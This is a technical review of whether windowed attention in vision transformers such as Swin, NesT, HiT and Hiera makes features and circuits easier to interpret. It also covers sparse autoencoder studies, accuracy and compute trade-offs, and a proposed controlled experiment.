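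NesT was a competitive image classifier for its time. Its largest version, with 68 million parameters, reached 83.8% on ImageNet, compared with 83.3% for Swin-B and 81.8% for DeiT-B, though it needed slightly more computation than either. When trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, a set of small images, it scored 82.56%, compared with 78.45% for Swin-B and 70.49% for DeiT-B. DeiT3-B, a later plain transformer, has since nearly closed the gap on ImageNet with 83.6%.

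### What HiT, NesT and Swin guarantee

The table compares the Base versions at 224 pixels. The last column gives ImageNet accuracy without extra training data.

| Model | What a final patch token can draw on | What the class score divides into exactly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiT without pooling | Its own patch | Single patches | 71.5% |
| HiT with average pooling | Its own group of patches | Patches in early layers, groups in later ones | 75.0% |
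| Swin | The whole image | Final tokens | 83.3% |
| NesT | The whole image | Final tokens | 83.8% |

Only HiT guarantees that each term in the sum describes one part of the image. Swin and NesT restrict attention in their early layers, but by the end they guarantee no more about where the evidence came from than any other model that averages its final tokens. HiT's own maps beat Grad-CAM and rollout on the same model, which supports premise 3 for strict separation but not for ordinary windowed attention.

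The Swin-T without shifted windows falls between the two extremes. It keeps the four quarters of the image separate until its last merge and is only 1.1 points less accurate than the usual version. Averaging its tokens just before that merge would make the class score an exact sum of contributions from the four quarters. The accuracy of this shortened model is unknown, and quarters are too coarse to separate a tumour from a marker beside it, but testing the model would show how much accuracy it loses by meeting a looser version of HiT's guarantee.

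## Does restricted attention make internal features and circuits easier to find?

There is no good evidence that windows make a model's internal features or circuits easier to find. Finding them requires examining the token vectors, because even HiT's exact sum shows only which patches support a class, not which features in those patches do. Windows should help by reducing the number of direct connections between tokens, but they don't directly reduce the number of features that share each token's vector, which is probably the bigger obstacle. In a comparison that included Swin and MaxViT, individual parts of both models had less distinct roles than parts of plain transformers did.

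### Features, superposition and circuits

A plain Base model represents each token with 768 numbers, but it probably has to recognise far more than 768 patterns. Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, sets out the usual explanation. A network can represent many more features than it has dimensions by adding their directions together:

$$x\approx\sum_j \alpha_j d_j+b$$

Here $x$ is the token, $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $\alpha_j$ is its strength, and $b$ is a constant. This arrangement, called superposition, works as long as only a few features are active at once.

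Suppose a token has only two numbers, and the network has to represent fur, grass and sky. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only fur is active, with a strength of 2, the token is (2, 0). The first number changes with all three features, so it has no clear meaning on its own. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. If fur and grass are both active with a strength of 1, the token is (0.5, 0.87). Measuring it along either feature's direction gives 0.5 instead of 1, because the features interfere with each other.

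A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features. A common version keeps only the $k$ strongest and rebuilds the token from them:

$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

The vector $z$ lists the strengths of all features, most of which are zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Training makes the rebuilt token $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$. The dictionary can be very large. In *Prisma*, an open-source toolkit for this kind of research, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) use 49,152 features for tokens of 768 numbers.

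A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them that accounts for something the model does. For example, features for an ear, an eye and a muzzle might activate a "dog face" feature in a later layer, which then raises the score for "dog". Finding a circuit requires working out which of the many possible connections matter.

### How many links windows remove

In each layer, an attention head can pass information between any two tokens that can attend to each other. Global attention over $N$ tokens allows $N^2$ links per head, including each token's link to itself. Windows of 7 by 7 tokens limit each token to 49 links, for a total of $49N$.

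| Grid | Tokens | Links with global attention | Links with 7 × 7 windows | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 14 (plain Base model) | 196 | 38,416 | 9,604 | 4 times |
| 56 × 56 (Swin's first stage) | 3,136 | 9,834,496 | 153,664 | 64 times |

The number of possible connections between features is much larger. If 32 features are active in every token, each link could connect 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs of features. On the 14 by 14 grid, that makes about 39 million pairs per head with global attention and 9.8 million with windows.

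Han and colleagues found that a feature is sometimes active on one patch because of something elsewhere in the image. Windows also narrow the search for the cause, since attention in a single windowed layer can bring in information from only 49 tokens.

The 64-fold reduction overstates the difference from a plain transformer, which doesn't use a 56 by 56 grid. Counting one head per layer, the 12 blocks of a Swin-T have about 447,000 links, or 407,000 without those that the masks block. A plain transformer with 12 layers and a 14 by 14 grid has about 461,000, so the windows do little more than offset the extra links from Swin's finer grid.

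These totals are also upper limits, because a trained head may put nearly all its weight on a few tokens or stay inactive, as most heads in Murphy's sparsest model do.

### Features share a token's numbers

Windows determine which tokens exchange information, but superposition occurs within each token. Even if a token attended to nothing else, the network could still store more than 768 features in that token's 768 numbers.

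Tokens in vision models seem to contain many active features. Joseph and colleagues report more than 500 per patch in a CLIP model, compared with 12 to 74 per token in GPT-2 Small, a language model. If two linked tokens each have 500 active features, there are 250,000 possible pairs of features between them, compared with 1,024 if each has 32. That is about 244 times as many, so a fourfold reduction in links would still leave about 61 times as many pairs.

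The autoencoders may partly explain the high count. Joseph and colleagues point out that researchers adapted the training methods from language models, and that methods designed for images might need fewer features. A CLIP model with 32-pixel patches also has only about 50 patches per image, so each patch has to represent a large area.

Attention windows could still reduce superposition indirectly, because a token that receives less information may need fewer features to represent it. That would be an advantage, but it has to be measured in a trained model and can't be inferred from the number of attention links.

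### Following a feature through Swin

In a plain transformer, each token keeps its position and vector length in every layer, so one can compare the same place in layer 3 and layer 9. Swin's merging steps prevent such a direct comparison. If we ignore normalisation, a merged token $y$ is

$$y=W_1x_1+W_2x_2+W_3x_3+W_4x_4$$

where $x_1$ to $x_4$ are the four old tokens and $W_1$ to $W_4$ are the parts of the learned matrix that apply to them. A feature with direction $d$ becomes $W_1d$ if it was in the top left token, and $W_4d$ if it was in the bottom right one. One feature for a vertical edge could therefore turn into four features after the merge, one for each place where the edge may have been.

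The merge also halves the number of values, from 384 to 192 the first time, so the network can't preserve every combination of features. By the last stage, each token covers an area that 64 tokens covered in the first, so a feature at one of those 64 positions has no single counterpart in the last stage. Researchers can still calculate how the merge transforms a direction, because the merge is linear, but this takes more work than in a plain transformer.

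Restricting attention can also make a circuit longer. Suppose a model has to relate the top left token of a 14 by 14 grid to the bottom right one. With global attention, one link is enough. In the third stage of a Swin-T, the information needs three blocks:

- A block with regular windows passes it to the 16 tokens in rows and columns 4 to 7.
- A block with shifted windows passes it from there to the nine tokens in rows and columns 8 to 10.
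- Another block with regular windows passes it to the bottom right token.

The direct link becomes 16 × 9 = 144 possible routes, even with only one head per block. Each token along the way also mixes in its own information. A trained network may use only a few of these routes, but someone looking for the circuit doesn't know in advance which ones.

Without shifts, information can't pass between the two corners until the next merge, so this part of the circuit can't exist. The usual Swin-T restricts attention less in deeper layers, so windows simplify the early layers most, where the features are usually already simple.

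### Simplifying circuits without windows

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reduces the number of connections in another way. It trains a sparse autoencoder on each layer of three plain transformers and averages each feature's strength over all tokens. A circuit then has one node per feature instead of one per feature at each position, so the number of links between tokens no longer affects the circuit's size. Averaging also makes the calculation about 200 times faster.

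The method estimates the importance of a connection from an earlier feature $u$ to a later feature $v$ by multiplying three quantities:

$$I(u\to v)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\cdot\frac{\partial v}{\partial u}\cdot(u-u')$$

$m$ is the class score minus the average score of all classes, and $u'$ is the median strength of $u$ across the dataset. Suppose $u$ has a strength of 3 in this image and a median of 1. If each unit of $u$ raises $v$ by 0.5, and each unit of $v$ raises $m$ by 4, the connection's importance is (3 − 1) × 0.5 × 4 = 4. The method works back from the last layer. In each layer, it keeps the features with the most important connections to those it has already chosen.

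To test a circuit, one sets all the other features to their medians and checks how much of the class score remains:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m_{\text{circuit}}-m_{\text{empty}}}{m_{\text{full}}-m_{\text{empty}}}$$

For example, scores of 10 for the full model, 9 for the circuit alone and 2 for the model with every feature set to its median give a result of (9 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 87.5%. The table gives averages over circuits of different sizes, measured on 1,500 ImageNet images.

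| How the circuit was chosen | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, best method | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Features, at random | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Features, simple method | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Features, best method | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The simple method ranks features by their total effect. The best method follows specific connections and corrects for noise in the derivatives. These two changes raised the ViT score by 29 points without changing the model's attention.

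The evidence for individual connections is weaker. When the researchers removed the circuit's features in one layer of the ViT, the circuit's later features weakened by 54.5% on average, but those in a random circuit weakened too, by 35.6%.

Averaging over tokens also discards location. In a photograph of two dogs, the circuit could show that an "ear" feature supports a "dog face" feature, but not which dog's ear supports which face. Windows might be more useful for a circuit that keeps track of positions. But averaging would avoid much of the difficulty that merging causes in Swin. The method could probably be adapted to Swin, but the paper tests only plain transformers.

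The paper also gives some reason to think that less mixing could keep certain features clearer. Some features in early layers respond to a particular row, column or patch. Similar features in deeper layers respond over wider areas, which the paper attributes to attention mixing positional information. But features don't generally become less clear with depth, since people rated the late layers better than the middle ones.

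Early features can also be very local without windowed attention. One first-layer feature detects L-shaped corners, but only when the whole corner falls within one patch. This makes it less useful as a general corner detector, and it would be easy to mislabel if the corners in all the example images happened to fall within single patches.

### What the parts of Swin and MaxViT do

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, compare the internal components of plain and windowed transformers directly. They divide a model's final representation $z$ into what each attention head and MLP adds to it:

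$$z=\sum_i c_i$$

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) introduced this approach for CLIP. The new version works backwards through a model's linear steps, so it can also handle Swin's merging and average pooling.

To describe the contributions in words, the researchers train linear maps from the contributions to CLIP's representation space, where they can compare them with phrases. For the feature "pattern", they use phrases such as "striped pattern" and "spotted pattern". A component scores high for "pattern" if its contribution and the full representation vary in the same way across images along the directions of those phrases.

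In one study, individual components of Swin and MaxViT didn't respond strongly to any one feature, though several together could represent it well. To find images that shared a particular feature, the study combined about nine components in these models and about three in the others. This suggests that restricting attention to windows doesn't give each component a clearer role.

The difference is smaller if we account for the number of components. The analysis divides the last layers of Swin-B into 134 components and those of the plain Base models into 65. Nine of 134 is about 7%, and three of 65 is about 5%. Swin's components may seem weak partly because the model divides the work among more heads.

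The next table compares the models in two other ways. The agreement columns show how closely the researchers' scores match a second ranking, which orders components by how well CLIP can use each one to recognise a described feature (1 is perfect agreement). For the last column, the researchers replaced the contributions of ten location-related components with their averages, then measured accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds.

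| Model | Agreement on which components represent a feature | Agreement on which features a component represents | Accuracy on the hardest group, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | 0.684 | 0.531 | 73.3% → 81.5% |
| DINO | 0.723 | 0.714 | 80.0% → 91.1% |
| DINOv2 | 0.703 | 0.716 | 96.7% → 97.8% |
| Swin-B | 0.801 | 0.628 | 83.4% → 87.1% |
| MaxViT-S | 0.849 | 0.681 | 77.7% → 81.4% |

Swin and MaxViT have the highest agreement in the first column, so the method seems to find their relevant components reliably. This doesn't mean that each component has a clear role, and the second column shows no advantage for these two models. Removing ten components raised accuracy by 3.7 points in both, compared with 8.2 for DeiT and 11.1 for DINO. This fits the finding that Swin and MaxViT spread features over more components. But ten components are a much smaller share of Swin and MaxViT, and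 the four models started from different accuracies.

The results are hard to attribute to windowed attention. Of the 128 heads among Swin's components, 64 are in its last stage, where attention is global for 224-pixel images. MaxViT alternates between windowed attention and attention to widely spaced tokens. The models also differ in depth and training.

Training explains at least one of the paper's main results. Balasubramanian and colleagues removed layers one at a time, starting from the end. CLIP and DINOv2, which were trained on other datasets, soon dropped to zero accuracy. DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT, which were trained on ImageNet, reached zero only after losing more than half of their layers. They conclude that models trained on ImageNet store useful features redundantly. Windowed attention doesn't seem to prevent this redundancy, which makes circuits harder to test because removing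 one copy of a feature may have little effect.

The decomposition also covers only direct contributions. If a head detects fur and a later head uses that information to recognise a dog, the decomposition attributes the effect to the later head. A circuit is supposed to show such indirect effects, so we can't tell from these results whether Swin's circuits are simpler.

### Scoring the units of 835 models

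*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) makes a much larger comparison, scoring more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. A unit is a single neuron or channel. If a unit has a value at every position in the image, the study averages those values.

Each test uses nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. A program predicts which of two new images activates the unit more, based on how similar they are to the examples. The unit's score is the average probability the program gives to the right answer over 20 tests, so 0.5 is chance. For individual units, the scores have a correlation of 0.80 with results from people who did the same task, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human answers would allow.

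The models' average scores range only from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet, an early convolutional network, scores highest, and more accurate models tend to score lower. The main analyses compare models by accuracy, layer type, depth and width, but not by the range of their attention. In an earlier study by the same group, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), people judged units from nine models, including plain transformers and convolutional networks but none with windowed attention.

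Windowed attention may keep a feature's activity close to the part of the image that causes it. The larger study couldn't show this advantage even if it separated windowed models from the rest, because its score averages activity over positions. A unit that responds exactly on a dog can have the same average activity as one that responds in a distant corner of the image.

Wider layers tend to have higher scores, as superposition would predict, because features have more room to separate. This could be a disadvantage for Swin-T, because each token has only 96 numbers in the first stage, where windows remove the most links. Tokens in a plain Base model have 768 throughout. But a first-stage token in Swin-T starts from 48 colour values, so it may also have fewer features to represent. The study measures width relative to other layers of the same network and reports that depth may account for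 part of the effect.

The scores fall over roughly the first fifth of a network's depth, then rise until the last tenth, where they fall again. So this study also found that units don't get steadily harder to interpret as information mixes.

It's less clear whether sparse autoencoders help. In an exploratory test, Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic difference in interpretability between a layer's original units and the features from two kinds of autoencoder. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, people who didn't know which were which rated features as clearly easier to interpret than neurons in every layer. The raters saw the patch that activated each feature most, and the paper found that this made interpretation much easier. Zimmermann and colleagues' automatic score doesn't use this information, which may explain the disagreement.

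Training also affects how easy features are to interpret. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) collected judgements from 377 people on sparse autoencoder features in six vision transformers. Features from DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP were generally harder to interpret than those from supervised transformers of similar size. A comparison between a supervised Swin and a plain DINOv2 could therefore favour Swin because of its training rather than its windowed attention.

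### What existing tools cover

Researchers have studied plain transformers more thoroughly partly because the tools for them are more convenient. The Prisma toolkit supports more than 75 models and comes with over 80 trained sparse autoencoders for CLIP and DINO. Joseph and colleagues name the ViT, CLIP and DINO families for images and ViViT and V-JEPA for video, but no Swin model. Having more published features for plain transformers is therefore not enough to conclude that they are easier to interpret.

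Weather models are another possible source of evidence. Aurora, a large forecasting model, processes the atmosphere with a three-dimensional version of Swin V2. In *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026) looked for the main directions in which its internal representations vary. The strongest direction separated winter from summer and accounted for 24.1% of the variation. Stormy days did not form a distinct cluster, though the sample contained only 17 of them.

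They also traced Aurora's representation of the Great Storm of 1987 back to its input with relevance propagation, which they had to adapt to follow information through the shifted windows. Hiding the 1% of input points with the highest relevance distorted the forecast 3.31 times as much as hiding random points. The method therefore found influential inputs for one storm, but it didn't identify internal features or connections between them. Richards and Balan (2025), in *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder*, trained linear classifiers to recognise concepts such as land and sea, but they studied the part of Aurora before the Swin layers.

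Sparse autoencoder studies of weather models have used other architectures. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) found features for physical phenomena in GraphCast, which passes information along a mesh covering the globe. Cheon studied SONNY, a small weather transformer, and found features for a European heatwave and a Pacific typhoon. Neither study compares a model with windowed attention to one without it.

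These studies show how much results can depend on the autoencoder. Cheon reports 975 usable features with a new type of autoencoder and 566 with a standard one, although part of the gap may come from defining "usable" differently for each. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained five autoencoders on the same layer of GraphCast, changing only the random seed. They scored how well each autoencoder's best feature matched the location of cyclones, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the scores ranged from 0.345 to 0.512. A difference of that size between a windowed and a plain model would be weak evidence if only one autoencoder were trained on each.

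### An experiment that could settle the question

A brief search found no studies that apply sparse autoencoders to Swin or that compare features or circuits in models that differ only in their attention windows. The search did not cover hybrid models or circuit studies of Swin, so relevant work may exist.

A direct test would be to train the same 12-layer plain transformer several times on the same images with the same objective, changing only the mask that determines which tokens can attend to each other. A mask adds no weights, so every version would have the same number of parameters.

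| Version | What each patch token can attend to | Links per head |
|---|---|---|
| Global | All 196 patch tokens | 38,416 |
| Fixed windows | The 49 tokens in its quarter of the image | 9,604 |
| Spaced groups | 49 tokens, two apart in each direction | 9,604 |

The spaced groups would separate the effect of locality from that of having fewer links. Both restricted versions divide the tokens into four groups of 49 that never mix, and they differ only in whether the tokens in a group are neighbours. If both had equally simple circuits, locality would not explain the simplicity. A fourth version with shifted windows could show whether routes through intermediate tokens make circuits harder to find.

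If patch tokens can attend to the [CLS] token, it can carry information from one window to another. In every version, [CLS] should therefore attend to all patches, but no patch should attend to [CLS].

A comparison of windowed and global models would also need to account for accuracy. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, using windowed attention in every layer of a small transformer lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, and less accurate models tend to have more interpretable units. Zimmermann and colleagues also tracked a ResNet-50 during training and found that its average interpretability score rose to around 0.93 in the first epoch, then declined as accuracy improved. The windowed model might seem easier to interpret only because it had learned less. Comparing it with an earlier checkpoint of the global model that had the same accuracy would help check this.

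For each layer, researchers would train several sparse autoencoders with different random seeds and tune them to reconstruct the tokens equally well. If the windowed model needed fewer active features per token, windows would be reducing superposition. People could then take the two tests from *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, in which they predict where a feature will be active in a new image and describe what it represents.

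One could measure circuit size by counting the features and positions needed to reach 80% faithfulness. This count should not average over tokens, since that would remove the links between tokens that windows are supposed to simplify. One would then change individual features to check that the connections are real. Premise 3 would gain support if the fixed-window model had smaller circuits than both the global model and the spaced-group model at similar accuracy.

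Much of the training may be unnecessary. A first test that needs little compute would be to apply sparse autoencoders to the global and fully windowed models that Shi and colleagues have already trained.

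## What locality costs in capability, and what the alternatives cost

Windowed attention reduces accuracy only slightly as long as a few layers can still connect the whole image. If every layer uses windows, accuracy can drop much more. Recent encoders with windowed attention therefore keep some global layers, and they use windows to save computation. Several other changes improve patch tokens while keeping attention global, usually with almost no loss of classification accuracy.

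Premise 4 has to allow for three possible drawbacks of windowed models. A windowed model may be less accurate than a global one trained on the same data with the same amount of computation. It may also improve less with larger size and more pretraining, or do worse on tasks that require relating distant parts of an image.

### How much computation windows save

For $N$ tokens of $C$ numbers each, an attention step takes roughly this many multiplications:

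$$\text{global: } 4NC^2+2N^2C\qquad\qquad \text{windows of } M\times M \text{ tokens: } 4NC^2+2M^2NC$$

The first term is the same in both and covers the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values and combine the heads. The second term covers comparing the tokens and mixing their values. *Iwin Transformer* (2025) describes how Swin's windows make attention computation grow linearly with image size instead of quadratically. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of tokens, which makes the second term 16 times as large with global attention but only four times as large with windows.

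The table applies the formulas to one layer of a plain Base model, which has 768 numbers per token and 16-pixel patches. It also includes the MLP, which takes $8NC^2$ multiplications. The windows are 7 by 7 tokens for the small image and 14 by 14 for the large one. The large image needs padding because 14 doesn't divide 64, but the count excludes it.

| Multiplications in one layer | 224 pixels (196 tokens) | 1,024 pixels (4,096 tokens) |
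|---|---|---|
| Attention matrices | 0.46 billion | 9.7 billion |
| MLP | 0.92 billion | 19.3 billion |
| Comparing and mixing, global | 0.06 billion | 25.8 billion |
| Comparing and mixing, windows | 0.01 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Saving for the whole layer | 3% | 45% |

At 224 pixels, windows save a plain transformer almost no computation, so there is little reason to use them for speed. Swin needs them even at that size because it starts with 3,136 tokens, compared with the plain transformer's 196. At 1,024 pixels, a common size for object detection, global attention accounts for nearly half of each layer's computation, and windows remove most of that.

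### Accuracy with and without pretraining

Windows build in the assumption that nearby patches are usually the most relevant, so the network doesn't have to learn this from examples, which helps when examples are few. Singh recounts that the first plain vision transformers matched convolutional networks only after pretraining on datasets much larger than ImageNet, such as Google's private collection of 300 million images. DeiT later made a plain transformer competitive using only ImageNet, by also training it to imitate another network.

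*Hiera* (Ryali, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compares plain and hierarchical models with and without masked pretraining, in which the network sees only some of an image's patches and learns, without labels, to reconstruct the rest. The plain models and Hiera used the masked autoencoder (MAE) version, and Swin used a similar method, SimMIM. All the scores are ImageNet accuracies, and no model used images from outside ImageNet.

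| Model | Parameters | Labels only | With masked pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 87 million | 82.3% | 83.6% |
| Swin-B | 88 million | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Hiera-B | 52 million | – | 84.5% |
| ViT-L | 304 million | 82.6% | 85.9% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | – | 85.4% |
| Hiera-L | 214 million | – | 86.1% |
| ViT-H | 632 million | 83.1% | 86.9% |
| Hiera-H | 673 million | – | 86.9% |

Without pretraining, Swin-B is one point more accurate than the plain ViT-B and uses slightly less computation. With masked pretraining, its lead shrinks to 0.2 points, and ViT-L beats Swin-L by 0.5. The two Large models aren't matched in size, though, since ViT-L has 50% more parameters and needs about 70% more computation. Part of Swin-B's original lead also came from how the plain model was trained, since DeiT3-B, a plain model with a better training recipe, reaches 83.6% from labels alone.

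Increasing the plain transformer's size from Base to Huge added only 0.8 points when it was trained with labels alone, but 3.3 points after masked pretraining.

Hiera shows that a strong model can use local attention in its early stages without losing accuracy. In the first two of its four hierarchical stages, a token attends only to tokens in the same square of 32 by 32 pixels, and the squares never overlap or shift. In the last two stages, attention is global. Ryali and colleagues built Hiera by simplifying an earlier model, MViTv2, whose early layers gave each token a coarse view of the whole image, much as PVT does. When they replaced that coarse view with attention inside the squares, accuracy stayed at 85.6% and speed rose from 374 to 531 images per second.

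In this fairly clean comparison, local attention did not reduce performance. But the comparison covers only the early stages, which make up eight of Hiera-L's 48 blocks. Plain transformers already tend to favour nearby patches at that depth, so local attention removed little exchange between distant patches.

Hiera's lead over the plain transformer also shrinks with longer pretraining and larger models. Hiera-L is 0.7 points ahead of ViT-L after 400 rounds of pretraining, but only 0.2 points ahead after 1,600. The lead falls from 0.9 points for the Base models to zero for the Huge ones. On Kinetics-400, a dataset of human action videos, the lead also shrinks with size, but Hiera-H still scores 87.8% to the plain model's 86.6%. Since Hiera also merges tokens, neither the lead nor its decline is due to local attention alone.

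The best recent matched test of windows themselves is still the one by Shi and colleagues, in which a small transformer lost 0.6 points of accuracy with windows in four layers and 8.4 points with windows in every layer. The windows were only four tokens wide and the model was trained only on ImageNet, so the loss might be smaller with larger windows or more pretraining. Nauen and colleagues found similar segmentation scores for Swin and the plain model after more pretraining, but these results don't establish whether it would be, because Swin doesn't restrict attention in every layer.

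The question remains open at large scale. *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (2026) concludes from its review of earlier work that the role of attention design in these models' performance "remains fundamentally unclear".

### Object detection without links between windows

An experiment on object detection gives a better idea of what a model loses when distant parts of the image can't exchange information. In *Exploring Plain Vision Transformer Backbones for Object Detection*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2022) built their design, ViTDet, from a plain transformer that they had pretrained with global attention. They added windows only when they fine-tuned it to detect objects in images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

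The windows are 14 by 14 tokens, so each covers 224 by 224 pixels, or about a twentieth of the image. Large objects often extend across several windows. The table gives results for a Large model with 24 blocks. Average precision (AP) runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, draws accurate boxes around them, and makes fewer false detections. Memory and time are relative to the version with windows only.

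| Attention | AP | Training memory | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows in all 24 blocks | 52.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shifted windows, as in Swin | 54.0 | – | – |
| Windows in 20 blocks, global in 4 | 54.6 | 1.39 | 1.16 |
| Global in all 24 blocks | 55.1 | 3.34 | 1.86 |

Removing every link between windows lowers the score by 2.2 points compared with global attention in all 24 blocks. Using global attention in four blocks recovers 1.7 of those points and needs less than half the memory of using it in all 24. All versions start from the same pretrained model, so the differences come from the attention pattern, not the training data or method.

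The 2.2 points probably understate the loss because, as Li and colleagues point out, the detector has further layers after the transformer that also pass information between windows. But the final half point between four global blocks and 24 may not be reliable, because in the Base model, global attention in all 12 blocks gave 50.4 AP, lower than the 51.2 from using it in four.

The position of the global blocks matters most for interpretation. Placing all four at the beginning gave 52.9 AP, no better than having none, even though every token can then contain information from the whole image. Placing them at the end gave 54.3, nearly as good as the 54.6 from spacing them evenly. The detector seems to benefit from exchanging deeper-layer features across the image. Keeping deep tokens local would therefore mean restricting attention in the layers where global attention helps most.

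Adding four convolutional blocks worked as well as using four global attention blocks. One convolutional version also scored 54.6 AP, with only about 5% more memory and time than windowed attention alone. As in NesT, the convolutions carry information across window borders and attention then spreads it, so these fast local operations also mix information across the image.

Detection is only a moderate test of how well a model relates distant parts of an image, since a dog is usually recognisable from its own pixels. Restricting attention to windows could reduce performance more on tasks such as following a long line through a picture or judging whether two distant shapes match.

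The same study compared ViTDet with detectors based on Swin. A plain Large model pretrained with MAE reached 55.6 AP, compared with 52.4 for Swin-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k labels. This order depends on the pretraining. When the plain model was also pretrained on ImageNet-21k labels, it reached 50.6 AP. It might have reached 51.6 with the relative position biases used in the main comparison, which would still put it slightly behind Swin-L.

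Masked pretraining raised the plain model's score by 4 points over training on ImageNet-21k labels, but raised the hierarchical MViTv2-L's by only 1.3. Li and colleagues used a simple adaptation of MAE for MViTv2 and didn't search for the best settings, so the hierarchical model might gain more. Still, the result fits the pattern on ImageNet, where built-in locality helps most when pretraining is weak.

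### What recent encoders use

There is no single standard design. *DINOv3*, from Meta, uses a custom version of the plain vision transformer. Its largest model has 6.7 billion parameters in 40 blocks and represents each token with 4,096 numbers, according to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025). Meta also trained smaller models to reproduce that model's output, some of them plain transformers and others convolutional ConvNeXt models. *DINOv3* presents them as options for users with less computing power.

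The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects in images, combines windowed and global attention. *A Distributed Framework for Privacy-Enhanced Vision Transformers on the Edge* (2025) describes SAM's encoder as a plain ViT-Huge whose 32 layers form four groups, each with seven windowed layers and one global layer. This is essentially ViTDet's arrangement, and the stated purpose of the windows is to reduce computation. SAM 2 uses a version of Hiera.

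The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL uses an encoder to turn images into tokens for its language model. Four of the encoder's layers use global attention, and the rest use windows of at most 8 by 8 patches. *Unified Pix Token And Word Token Generative Language Model* (2026) reports that Qwen's developers redesigned the encoder for performance and efficiency, and notes that their diagram seems to show only one global layer, at the end. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) examined an encoder with the same windows and found four global layers evenly spaced among 32, so the diagram probably shows one group of layers in a repeating pattern.

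All these windowed designs are meant to reduce computation or improve performance, not to make the model more interpretable. They also don't keep deep tokens local. In SAM and in encoders with Qwen's layout, any token can use information from the whole image from the eighth layer on, and the last layer uses global attention.

When the encoder from *Stress Tests REVEAL* processes video, a token in a windowed layer attends to 64 of 2,048 tokens, or 3.1% of the input. A mask also blocks attention between short groups of frames, even in the four global layers, so no token attends to a different group in any of the 32 layers. Only the language model can relate events in different groups.

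The study also calculated how well queries and keys from different groups would match without the mask. In the last layer, these scores differed from those within a group by only 0.03, so tokens in different groups seem similar enough to attend to one another. This doesn't show that the encoder would understand videos better without the mask. Testing that would require training a version without it and comparing the two on questions about the order of events.

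### Better patch tokens under global attention

Restricting attention may be unnecessary if patch tokens only need to represent what lies at their positions. The alternatives below leave attention global, so they can't guarantee that a token's information comes from its own part of the image. HiT does guarantee this, but it loses 8.6 points of accuracy.

Adding registers is the simplest change. Darcet and colleagues found that one register removes the visible artefacts from attention maps, but they used four because this gave better results overall. Four registers lengthen a 256-patch sequence by only 1.6%. *DINOv3* cites later work that adds registers without retraining the model.

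Darcet and colleagues trained three kinds of model with and without registers. They tested the frozen models on ImageNet classification and ADE20K segmentation. They also used LOST, a method that finds objects without labels by comparing patch tokens. The LOST score is the percentage of PASCAL VOC 2007 images in which the method correctly locates an object.

| Model | ImageNet | ADE20K | Finding objects |
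|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7% → 84.7% | 38.9% → 39.1% | 11.7% → 27.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2% → 78.1% | 26.6% → 26.7% | 38.8% → 37.1% |
| DINOv2 | 84.3% → 84.8% | 46.6% → 47.9% | 35.3% → 55.4% |

Registers cause almost no loss of accuracy. They greatly improved object discovery for DeiT-III and DINOv2 but made it slightly worse for OpenCLIP. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* compared published DINOv2 models of four sizes and found that those with registers were 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet.

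But removing outliers with registers doesn't stop ordinary background tokens from representing the main object. Shi and colleagues found that registers slightly lowered Point-in-Box, which measures how often the most [CLS]-like token lies on the object, from 42.7% to 41.5% in a supervised model and from 39.8% to 37.6% in OpenCLIP.

**Masked-patch training.** DINOv2's training includes a masked-patch task, iBOT, which may explain its good position and pixel scores. MAE, another masked-patch method, greatly improved detection in experiments by Li and colleagues. Their plain Large model scored 50.0 AP without pretraining, 49.6 after pretraining on ImageNet labels and 54.6 after MAE pretraining on the same images. But they trained the whole network further for detection, so these scores don't show how good the patch tokens were beforehand.

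MAE can also save computation because it removes the hidden patches from the encoder's input. Ryali and colleagues say such training is 4 to 10 times as fast as ordinary supervised training, though the long schedules that give the best results partly offset this gain. They also found that masked pretraining made several built-in spatial preferences unnecessary. They removed MViTv2's relative position embeddings and convolutions, and the simplified model reached 85.6%, compared with 85.3% for the original trained on labels. This supports the idea that a model can learn useful locality from its training task.

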